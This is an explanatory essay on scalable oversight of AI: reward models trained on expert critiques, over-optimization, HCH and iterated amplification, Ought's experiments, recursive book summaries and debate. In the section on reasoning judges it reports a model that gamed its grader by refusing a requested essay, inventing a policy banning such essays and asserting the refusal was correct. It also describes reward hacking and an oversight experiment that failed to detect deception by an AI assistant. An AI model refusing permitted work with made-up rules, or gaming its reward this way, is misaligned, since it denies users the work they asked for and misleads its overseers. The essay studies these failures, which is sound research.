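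However, the models in these experiments had probably learned most of the answers in their original training, and they mainly learned from the labels what to report. A model can't report an overseer's considered judgment about a new kind of contract this way if its original training included nothing relevant. The cheap labels also helped because they were right more often than not. Some of the hurried judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were wrong more often than right, and adding more labels like theirs would teach a model to prefer the wrong answer.

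### Stories and research plans

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) ran the whole loop with AI models in every role. In one experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 took the place of the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each piece of work before scoring it out of 100. The reward model started as a copy of the model in training, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert model.

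Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded samples and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and measured each cheaper method by the share it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{score before training}}$$

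Because the expert model gives all the scores in the formula, recovering 80% of the gap on stories means raising the expert's score by about 31 points.

The simplest way to use fewer expert judgments is to give the weak model the expert's grading instructions and train on the scores it assigns. When Ye and Benton did this, the expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps while training kept optimizing for the weak model's scores. This is over-optimization, and it happens because better writing raises both scores early in training, but later the easiest remaining ways to gain points are the ones the weak model overrates. Nothing in training corrects for that, so Ye and Benton had to have the expert check the work every 50 to 100 steps to stop at the peak.

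| Reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with updated prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader after fine-tuning | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The second method changes only the weak grader's prompt. In its main version, the expert model turned ten graded examples into a scoring guide. The researchers generated up to 20 such guides, kept the three that produced the best agreement with the expert, and wrote new ones when the expert's scores began to fall. On stories, nearly all the improvement came from the first set of guides. On research plans, the guides did no better than the original instructions. The story run used about 3,000 expert samples, mostly to choose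 between guides and check for over-optimization. Picking the examples where the two graders disagreed most worked no better than picking at random.

Fine-tuning, which trains the grader further on the expert's critiques, worked much better. For stories, the version that used the fewest expert critiques began with 3,000 and added 1,500 on new stories every 500 steps. The first batch had to be large because training on a small one made the grader agree with the expert less than it had before training. If the expert were a person who was paid $50 an hour and took five hours per judgment, 5,000 judgments would cost $1.25 million, compared with $25 million for 100,000.

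The critiques turned out to be more useful than the scores. A reward model that learned to predict only the score over-optimized within 200 steps of every update, even with the largest set of examples. One that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that had both. The warehouse owner's contract shows why this might be. If he rates a clause 3 out of 10, many features of the clause could explain the rating. If he adds that the limit on liability is zero on the first day, the reward model can look for the same fault in other drafts. An overseer who has thought for five hours can usually explain the verdict, and a developer who keeps only the number is wasting much of what those hours cost. (The jam experiment is a warning that asking for reasons may also change the rating, at least on matters of taste.)

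Ye and Benton also looked for a way to tell in advance whether a reward model was good enough. Let *R* be the expert's score for an attempt, and *A* the amount by which the reward model scores it above the average attempt at the same task. Training makes attempts with a high *A* more likely, so a small step of size *η* should change the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}[R \cdot A]$$

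This is positive whenever the two graders' scores tend to rise and fall together. But the estimate was usually too optimistic, and it often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling. One possible reason is that a model's stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long. A developer would therefore have to keep consulting the expert during training.

### A model in the expert's place

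Claude Opus is a convenient expert because it can grade 100,000 stories under the same instructions. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Human experts can disagree far more, as the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses did, and a reward model would then have to learn whose judgment to predict.

Opus also reached its verdicts by reading the work and reasoning about it, without days of research, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward model can predict verdicts that depend on facts found through research. For example, an overseer's verdict on a contract might depend on a court ruling that she finds in the fourth hour. To predict that verdict, the reward model would have to know the ruling already or find it itself.

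Recovering 100% of the gap only means that Opus rates Haiku as highly as it would after direct training, and people might not agree with Opus's ratings. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people scored the same answers. On task quality, the AI judges agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with one another, but this fell to 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and an AI judge scored how well AI agents chose experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses, which is close to what Haiku was learning to do. The experts' scores correlated at 0.73 with each other but only at 0.41 and 0.54 with the AI judge's, although with 60 cases the margins of error overlap.

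### Judges that reason before they score

A developer can also give the predictor more time, much as an overseer might spend an hour on an item instead of a minute. Since at least 2024, researchers have trained reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

The extra computation helps most on problems that have to be worked out. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two judges trained on the same data, one that reasons first and one that answers immediately. On reasoning problems, the larger reasoning judge was right 98.3% of the time and the immediate one 90.9%, but on difficult chat conversations the immediate judge did better, at 85.1% against 81.1%. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised the reasoning judge's overall accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.9%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports large gains in maths and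 coding, but small gains or even losses in safety and general knowledge. Reasoning sometimes hurt because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. *LitBench* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning cut one type of reward model's accuracy at judging stories from just under 78% to 72%. McMackin and Slovic found a similar pattern in people.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied how long a judge reasoned before scoring and measured its agreement with a stronger model on a scale where 100 is perfect. Agreement was 79.9 when the judge wrote 43 tokens on average, 86.0 with 200 tokens, and 89.3 with 982. The first roughly fivefold increase in reasoning raised agreement by about six points, and the second by about three.

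Liu and colleagues then used their judges to train other models. When the judge scored immediately, the models over-optimized, even with the largest judge. When the judge reasoned at length, the stronger model's scores for their work kept rising, but one of the models was earning its high scores with a trick. Asked for an essay about personal habits, it refused, invented a policy that banned such essays, and added a note that the refusal was correct. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. Rewriting the stronger model's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model that used the trick also beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

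There was no essay, which anyone who had asked for one would have noticed within seconds. Longer reasoning had made the small judge match the stronger model more closely, but the stronger model had a serious blind spot. Ye and Benton's measure would also count a trick like this as a gain if it fooled Opus, so high recovery is reassuring only if the expert is hard to fool.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, the reasoning judges produced worse writers, according to a larger reference model. In one series, a judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' findings, because Raychev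 and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether the final verdict was right. When Liu and colleagues did the same, the models trained with those judges over-optimized. Liu and colleagues' more successful judges had first learned to imitate the stronger model's written reasoning. As with Ye and Benton's critiques, learning the expert's reasons along with the verdicts helped. Raychev and colleagues' ranking is also uncertain, because a different AI judge preferred the immediate judges' writers in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

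### Drafts the overseers never read

Wentworth objected that human feedback selects for work that looks good. A reward model can fail this way even if every considered judgment it learned from was sound. Suppose that in the first batch of contracts, the clauses overseers liked tended to list more exceptions. A reward model could predict their verdicts quite well by counting exceptions. The AI system would then learn to add dozens of exceptions, and the reward model would give high scores to clauses that any overseer would reject after reading them carefully. The five hours overseers spent on each clause don't prevent this, because they never saw a clause like that.

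The usual reply is to collect new judgments on the system's latest work, as the loop does. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with a large reward model standing in for the human and a much smaller one learning from it. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, especially when the smaller model trained on all the judgments so far instead of only the newest. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and no method had eliminated over-optimization by the end of the fourth.

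Ye and Benton's experiments also support fresh sampling. They restarted the story training from the beginning with reward models from different rounds. Training with the first-round reward model, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full gap, but training with the second-round or third-round model did. The later reward models had also seen more examples in total, which may explain part of the improvement. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels collected during training to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance, partly by choosing comparisons about which the reward model was uncertain. They extrapolate that, at larger scale, their method would need about a thousandth as many labels.

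New judgments are necessary because new faults keep appearing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults in a model's stories, with the training step at which its method began penalizing each one. At step 10 the characters exchanged dramatic lines that contradicted one another, at step 15 the stories contained scraps of garbled text, and by step 55 the characters gave long philosophical lectures. Most readers would spot these faults quickly. But a five-hour judgment could catch a fault that a two-minute one would miss, such as a contract clause that fails only when two other clauses apply.

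Fresh sampling also brings back the problem of latency. One of Ye and Benton's smallest updates used 1,500 stories. If 50 overseers divided that many new drafts among themselves and spent five hours on each, every round would take nearly four weeks.

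## Replacing one long thinker with many short ones

A reward model that predicts long judgments still has to learn from people who spent five hours on each contract. Christiano's alternative was to divide the thinking among many copies of the overseer, each working for only a few minutes. The idea behind it, called factored cognition, is to solve a hard problem by splitting it into small tasks, each done by someone who sees only that task. If this works well enough, the copies together could reach the verdict one person would have reached after a year, without anyone having to think for that long.

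### A working year in three hours

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", works much like the oracle Christiano used to define considered judgment. The overseer, Hugh, gets a question and can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Each copy sees only the question he is asked.

Suppose Hugh, the warehouse owner, has half an hour to rate the clause that caps his supplier's liability. He might ask what a week without deliveries would cost him, how often such software fails, whether a court would enforce the cap, which losses buyers usually exclude from such a cap, and whether any other clause changes its meaning. The copy who gets the question about the court also has half an hour, and he splits his question again. Near the bottom of the tree, the questions are small enough to answer directly, such as what a judge decided in one case. Each copy then combines the answers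 he receives and passes the result back up. The questions have to shrink on the way down, because if every copy passed his question on unchanged, none would ever be answered.

If each copy asks *b* questions and the tree has *L* levels, the number of people in it is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{L-1} = \frac{b^L - 1}{b - 1}$$

With five questions and half an hour each, the tree grows like this:

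| Levels | People | Total thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 31 | 15.5 hours |
| 4 | 156 | 78 hours |
| 5 | 781 | 390.5 hours |
| 6 | 3,906 | 1,953 hours |

Six levels add up to almost exactly a working year of thought. If all the copies on a level work at the same time, the verdict takes about three hours. But no copy has thought about contracts for more than 30 minutes.

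HCH itself has no limit on the number of levels. In the discussion under Christiano's post, someone asked how hard a problem ten levels of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would contain 1.1 billion people and do about three million years of thinking. One commenter answered that it might start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if the copies could refer one another to earlier work, but most commenters were less optimistic.

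### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can copy the owner 3,906 times, so Christiano proposed approximating the tree with iterated amplification. A developer first trains a model to imitate the answers the owner gives after half an hour alone. The owner then answers harder questions with help from several copies of this model, and the developer trains a second model to imitate those assisted answers. The second model approximates a two-level tree, because it imitates the owner working with imitations of himself. The owner next works with copies of the second model, and so on. After six rounds of training, the model approximates the six-level tree.

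The owner never spends more than half an hour on an example, however deep the imitated tree becomes. If each round used 1,000 examples, six rounds would take 3,000 hours of his time, and the final model could then rate any number of contracts. Having people think for a working year about each of 1,000 examples would take two million hours. This is how the scheme is meant to get around the cost premise.

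Christiano said he didn't know whether systems built this way would match the abilities of the underlying learning algorithm. He also saw a tension between capability and safety. As the person becomes more guarded about the answers he receives, the system can do less but is more likely to reflect the person's interests.

Mistakes can also build up. If each copy errs 1% of the time, and one error anywhere spoils the verdict, a four-level tree of 156 copies is right only 21% of the time ($0.99^{156} \approx 0.21$). But most verdicts don't depend on every answer below them, and a careful person can ask about the same thing in two ways to catch errors. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which studies language models that hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves, adds that one long train of thought can also carry a mistake to the end. A recursive system discards the working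 once a subtask is finished, so a mistake in the working spreads to other subtasks only if it affected the answer.

### The dispute over 2^100 business owners

When Shah mentioned iterated amplification as a way to get the benefit of a year's study, a commenter objected that it simulates more people rather than giving one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He wrote that a team of 2^100 copies of the business owner could perhaps draft a contract at least as well as an owner who was already an expert.

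Wentworth questioned whether HCH would have the same benefits as a person thinking for a long time. He saw no reason to expect it to do "anything remotely similar to that".

One answer used the example of buying a house. A buyer might be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and care about dozens of features such as safety and price. Given enough time, she would check every feature of every neighbourhood herself. If she had many clones, she could instead assign one to each check. Other clones would combine these findings into a judgment of each neighbourhood, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, the first stage takes 120,000 checks. At ten minutes per check, this would take one person about ten working years, but the clones could finish in ten minutes by working at the same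 time.

The example works well because the crime rate in one neighbourhood can be looked up without knowing house prices in another, and no clone has to learn anything difficult. But it leaves out that people who view fifty houses often discover they care about something that wasn't on their list, such as light. The clones report on the features the buyer thought of at the start, and none of them sees enough houses to find out that the list was wrong.

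Wentworth concluded that the argument assumes problems factor, that is, split into parts people can solve separately. The reply was that it does, and that in an alignment scheme the problem that has to factor is judging how good the AI's proposed action is. Another commenter understood the hope to be that many short thinkers would split up their goals well enough to be comparable to one long thinker, and thought Ought was founded to test this. Christiano confirmed that this was what he had in mind, and added, "We don't know if all will go well."

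Wentworth replied that HCH is more like "an infinite bureaucracy". The total thinking time may be enormous, but it is split among people who each think briefly and see only their own piece, so the tree's structure doesn't resemble one mind working on a problem. Shah accepted this and said the comparison with a long thinker was mostly an aid to intuition and didn't need to be literally true. The argument for safety requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert. Wentworth thought that made more sense.

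The remaining claim is therefore about ability, and it depends on whether the problem can be split. It is weaker than the substitution premise, which requires the same verdict that long deliberation would reach. The difference hardly matters for whether a court would enforce the cap, because a team as capable as an expert will usually reach the expert's answer. But it can matter for how much risk the owner should accept, because a very capable team of copies who have each thought about it for half an hour could still disagree with the person the owner would have become after a year of thinking about it.

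### What nobody in the tree has time to learn

A year of studying law would make the owner a better judge of every clause he reads. In the tree, every copy begins as the same untrained owner and stops after half an hour. The copy at the top may receive five excellent answers about contract law, but he has to understand and compare them without legal training.

One critic, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, put this into a simple model. Suppose that understanding a problem better leads people to ask better questions about it, so that each answer multiplies their progress by 1 + *c*. If they start with a progress of 1, then after *n* answers they have

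$$f(n) = (1 + c)^n$$

The copy at the top gets full, expert-quality answers, so *c* is large, but he has time for only a few of them. A long thinker has to answer her own questions in a few seconds each, so she gains perhaps a thousandth as much from each one, but she can ask many more. If *c* is 0.5 for the copy at the top, five answers bring him to 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The long thinker gains 0.05% per question, so she needs about 4,060 questions to catch up, which takes 34 hours at 30 seconds each. After that she keeps improving, while he stays at 7.6 however many levels there are below him.

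Those values are invented, and real progress is much less smooth. Still, the model explains how a tree could do well up to some level of difficulty and fail beyond it. Above that level, the person at the top can't build enough understanding in his half-hour, even if every answer he gets is perfect. He could ask a copy which questions to ask, but the critic doubts that this helps much, because finding the right question often takes most of the effort and depends on what one has learned from earlier answers. Copies also have to put everything they learn into text, which can't convey a skill that comes only from seeing many examples, like the intuitions Kahneman and Klein studied.

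Giving each copy more time would help. HCH is a family of trees, HCH(*H*, *t*), where *H* is the person and *t* is how long each copy may think. If *t* is ten seconds, nobody could read the clause, but if it is a year, the copy at the top could study contract law himself and the objection would disappear. The dispute is over whether some *t* in between is long enough for hard problems and short enough to be useful. Nobody knows whether even an hour would be enough. Iterated amplification needs a short *t* because a real person has to supply the training examples. At a year each, 1,000 examples would take 1,000 working years in every round.

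A developer could also change *H*. If the owner studies law for a year before the first round, every copy in the tree starts with that education. The tree then has to replace only the hours of thought about each new contract, not the year of study.

Another reply is that the models can retain what the copies forget, because each round of iterated amplification trains on the previous round's work. A later model could start out knowing things that earlier copies had to work out. One defender argued that it doesn't matter if a particular tree fails on important problems, so long as the next round does better. This is a good answer for the models, but the owner still has half an hour per question. He would be combining the answers of a model that by then understands contract law much better than he does, which is close to the position he was in with his lawyer.

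The simplest reply is that a copy who runs out of time can leave notes for the next one, as scientists do for their successors. Ought tested how well this works.

### A relay of programmers

Ought (2018) built two web apps for its experiments on factored cognition. In Mosaic, people answered questions in a tree, much as in HCH. Relay had no tree, so that the team could see how people would choose to divide the work.

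In the relay game, which Shlegeris had suggested, each programmer worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then handed over the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that can check answers automatically, and would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

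The 48 hours of work averaged only 72 minutes for each of the 40 puzzles, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Many of the unsolved puzzles had received no more work than one person might have needed, and only 25 had more than five players. The organisers concluded that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in a relay than alone, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously and thought players might improve with experience.

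Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed their whole ten minutes to read it. One participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the full puzzle. The longest chain had 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and it failed at least partly because of a single wrong line of code. Nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the mistake. A programmer who had written the whole program might have noticed it quickly, because she would have remembered what each part was supposed to do.

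Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person on a puzzle that needed about five hours. That is over 250 hours, or more than 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He expected people to do better with half an hour each. If he was right about the slowdown, 103 volunteers were too few to show whether a relay can solve hard puzzles. They could show only that it wastes a great deal of labour, which would matter much less if the players were copies of a cheap model.

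### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's next published experiment was closer to an overseer's job because people judged an argument instead of solving a problem. Ought (2020) had an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and make a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. Some judged whether a quotation supported a smaller claim, and others whether the smaller claims, if true, established the main one. The team accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

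The analysis covers 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-layer argument, the method classified 69% of claims correctly. It accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. A rule that rejects an argument for one bad step will tend to reject many true claims along with the false ones. If judges accept each step of a sound four-step argument 80% of the time, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time.

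The 69% also overstates the method's accuracy, because the team chose the best way of combining the judgments after seeing the results. Two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one had finished college, but the evidence was scattered and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Under one setting, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. People are bad at noticing missing evidence, and a judge who sees only one step is even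 less likely to notice it.

Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better, and they might, since several of the steps were still complicated. But the experiment tested the method on easy material. The reviews were about a page long, which takes a few minutes to read, and the method did much worse than simply reading them.

### Books the raters had not read

The most successful test used a task with an obvious way to split it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined several summaries for the model to summarise again, and so on until one short summary covered the whole book. The model also saw its summaries of earlier parts so it could follow the story.

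Human raters compared two summaries of the same text, which was either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries. They judged each summary only against that text, so they never had to read the whole book. Having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. The models did most of the reading so that people could judge the upper levels. Iterated amplification divides the work in much the same way, but here the team decided in advance how to split the task.

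For the final test, the team paid two people to read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, write a summary and rate the other summaries of it. On a seven-point scale, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5. Human summaries sometimes got those scores too, but on average the model's were much worse, and they often read like lists of events.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries of any of the pieces. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A rater who saw only the passage could easily have approved that summary. More training on the upper levels didn't fix such problems, and dividing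 the book better might not either. In a novel where resentment builds up through many small remarks, each remark is too minor to be included in a chapter summary, so the person judging the top level never learns that the book is about resentment.

A contract can have the same structure. A clause on page four and another on page forty may each be harmless alone, and a copy who reads only one of them will say it is harmless. Together they may harm the owner, but only someone who reads both can notice this.

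### Splitting an answer into claims

Overseers can also use decomposition while still seeing the whole text. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tested an interface that keeps two full chatbot answers on the screen and also breaks them into short claims, each with a single piece of information. It shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Each of 160 people judged which answer was more helpful in five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one.

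They agreed with the reference answer 66.3% of the time with the new interface, compared with 61.6% with the old one, and took an average of 18 seconds longer. Guessing would give 50%. The gain was larger, 6.4 points, for the 138 people who were not fully certain of their choices. In a smaller trial with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the shading. These differences are too small to mean much with so few participants.

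The reference answers came from a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with other people's ordinary ratings. The study doesn't show whether the interface brought people closer to the judgments they would have reached after an afternoon's work. The team had also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. Even so, five points of accuracy is a good gain for 18 seconds, and a developer could use such an interface without first deciding whether HCH makes sense.

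Shi and colleagues say the interface doesn't suit judgments of coherence, tone or style. One participant liked it but warned that analysis could mislead people who didn't also read the text as a whole.

### Wentworth against the org chart

In 2022 Wentworth returned to the subject in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He guessed that factored cognition seemed plausible mainly to people fresh out of university. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at splitting up intellectual work. Defenders of HCH said that its copies, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too, and that their organisations fail anyway because coordination is hard.

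Wentworth also cited the relay game. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Shah had also predicted this for the easier puzzles. Wentworth credited Ought with running the experiment, but complained that newcomers to the field were instead learning about papers that got decent results by choosing tasks that were easy to split and fixing the split by hand. The book summaries fit that description.

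One commenter replied that companies obviously achieve things no individual could. Wentworth agreed, but said that a hundred people can do more than one simply because they work a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition requires them to succeed even when nobody does a large piece of the thinking. Assembly lines show that some problems can be split this way, but he worried that solving alignment would involve at least one problem that people could not split without missing something crucial, and that one might be enough to make the approach fail. Another commenter had seen this in hardware design. Ten engineers could build a better device than one, he wrote, but only because they constantly explained things to each other until each understood most of the project. They needed that understanding because the best fix for a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm. In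 his view, a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed to build the device.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about alignment, thought Wentworth was relying too much on human organisations. Economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organisations to people wanting different things, and copies of one person would want the same thing. Dai asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour still wouldn't be enough. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were all on the same side and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house in the early pandemic where everyone trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They no longer needed to negotiate once they put a price on risk and let each person decide what was worth paying for. They had lacked information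 about one another's costs, which goodwill doesn't supply. Dai replied that gathering such information is hard for a household but not for an infinite tree of free workers.

Shah was more hopeful and pointed to other differences. A human organisation has to train every new employee in its procedures, while a developer could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. A hundred rounds of iterated amplification with two questions each would also approximate a team of 2^100 members, far larger than any organisation in history. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said that, if so much depended on them, researchers should be testing them on people now. He rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

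He also raised a danger that shared goals might not prevent. Suppose a copy deep in the tree finds an argument that seems so urgent he sends it up in place of an answer. If it is gripping enough, the next copy passes it on too, whether or not it is sound. An enormous tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those people were most inclined to repeat. Training similarly favors answers that persuade a hurried rater, but in the tree this can happen without anyone trying to mislead. Wentworth thought that regular experiments would help keep a tree's answers accurate, and that people who knew about the danger might watch for it.

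Shah and Wentworth both tried to imagine a tree made up of copies of themselves. Shah thought his copies would do much better than he would alone, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would also do much better, but that they would refuse to work as a bureaucracy and would talk to one another instead. They agreed that small teams would help, but disagreed about whether the benefit survives when each member is limited to a brief task and a written answer. On that question, Shah's case depends on procedures nobody has yet designed, while Wentworth's is based on organisations that could not copy their best employee.

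### Decomposition with current models

Language models have made large trees cheap to run, so researchers no longer need 1,500 volunteers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes empirical tests of such oversight schemes as limited, and notes that splitting a task can cause new failures when the pieces are vague or lose their context. It also describes a more selective approach, in which a model handles the subtasks it is confident about and sends the rest to people. This saves human time, but it relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

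A person or a model also has to decide how to divide the task into subtasks. According to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a list written by people suits work with a known procedure, such as software development, but is too rigid to adapt to each new input. Letting the model choose the subtasks is more flexible, but the overseer then has to trust it to choose the right ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks to people helped with factual questions and reading comprehension, which split easily, but failed completely at detecting deception by an AI assistant. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but nobody had to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Someone reading the whole conversation might have sensed that something was wrong before they could say what. Success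 on the reading questions is little reassurance, because deception is one of the things overseers most need to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues expect similar trouble in research with no clear test of success. Splitting such a task may only produce smaller tasks that still need judgment. They also say that existing methods can't combine answers that are uncertain and related to one another. Suppose a safety argument has ten parts, and a different copy judges each part 90% likely to hold. If the parts are independent, the whole argument has a 35% chance of holding ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). If all ten rest on the same experiment, the chance could be as high as 90%. The copy at the top sees ten identical reports in either case. He can ask what each report is based on, but he then has to understand the experiments within his half hour.

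For work that is hard to split into parts, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise. Each specialist looks at the same item and only rules out answers within their own field. A cardiologist, for example, might say that a patient's trouble is not the heart without knowing what it is, and her years of training let her do this in a few minutes. A model can learn from many such partial judgments even if no single person could give the full answer.

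## Using AI arguments and assistance to shorten the human's work

In an HCH tree, people do all the reading and thinking, though each copy works only briefly. The third form of the substitution premise is that AI systems can do the long work instead. They read the contract, look up the law and argue about what it means, and the owner judges only the point that decides the verdict. If this works, he could reach in a few minutes the verdict he would have reached by doing everything himself.

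*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version of this approach. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each agent for exposing the other's mistakes.

### One false step in a thousand

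Suppose the warehouse owner wants to know the most he could lose under his contract. An AI system, the drafter, answers $200,000 and supports this with an argument of 1,024 steps. In each step it reads a clause or a court ruling, adds or removes a possible loss, and writes down the running total. Step 700 wrongly leaves out spoiled stock. The drafter relies on a clause on page four that makes the supplier pay for it, but overlooks a clause on page forty that cancels this promise for refrigerated goods.

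At three minutes a step, the owner would need 51 hours to check the whole argument. In a debate, a second AI system, the critic, checks it instead and tries to win. The drafter states the total after step 512, and the critic accepts it, so the mistake must come later. The critic disputes the drafter's total after step 768, so the mistake is in steps 513 to 768. Each exchange halves the range. After ten exchanges, the drafter and critic agree on the total before step 700 but not after it. The owner reads the two clauses and rules for the critic.

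The drafter can't escape detection by misstating a total along the way, because the critic would dispute that total and the search would move to the steps before it. If a dishonest critic disputes a sound argument, the search ends at a sound step and the owner rules for the drafter. Debate also helps with clauses that are harmful only in combination, because the critic, unlike a copy in the tree, has read both pages and can show them to the owner side by side.

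### The formal version

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, debate can reduce the number of judgments people have to make when checking an AI's work. One of its motivating examples is a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. The paper models human judgment as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and a task as a set of instructions that takes *T* steps to carry out. Any step may call for a human judgment, so checking all the work could take as many as *T* judgments. With two competing AI systems, people have to make only a fixed number of judgments, however large *T* is.

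In the simplest version, the drafter writes out all *T* steps, the critic names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. As in the contract example, the honest side wins because the critic has no false step to name when the work is sound, and an honest critic can find a false step by redoing the work. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Both systems predict what people would say about each step, so only the judge's questions go to real people.

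People don't all give the same answer, so the researchers also proved a version in which the black box returns yes with some probability. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The drafter excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the drafter wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

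This version requires that the final verdict not depend too delicately on people's answers. If the probability of a yes changes by at most *δ* on every question, the probability of the final verdict must change by less than *Kδ*, for some number *K*. The judge then needs on the order of *K*² human answers. When *K* is small and *T* is large, this is far fewer than checking all *T* steps would take. But if the verdict depends on every one of *T* uncertain steps, *K* can be as large as *T*, and *K*² is then more than it would take to check everything. The constants are also so large that even with *K* equal to 1, the protocol as written requires roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step. (The researchers' computer-checked version uses different constants.) The theorem describes how the number of answers grows, but it is no guide to how many a developer would need in practice.

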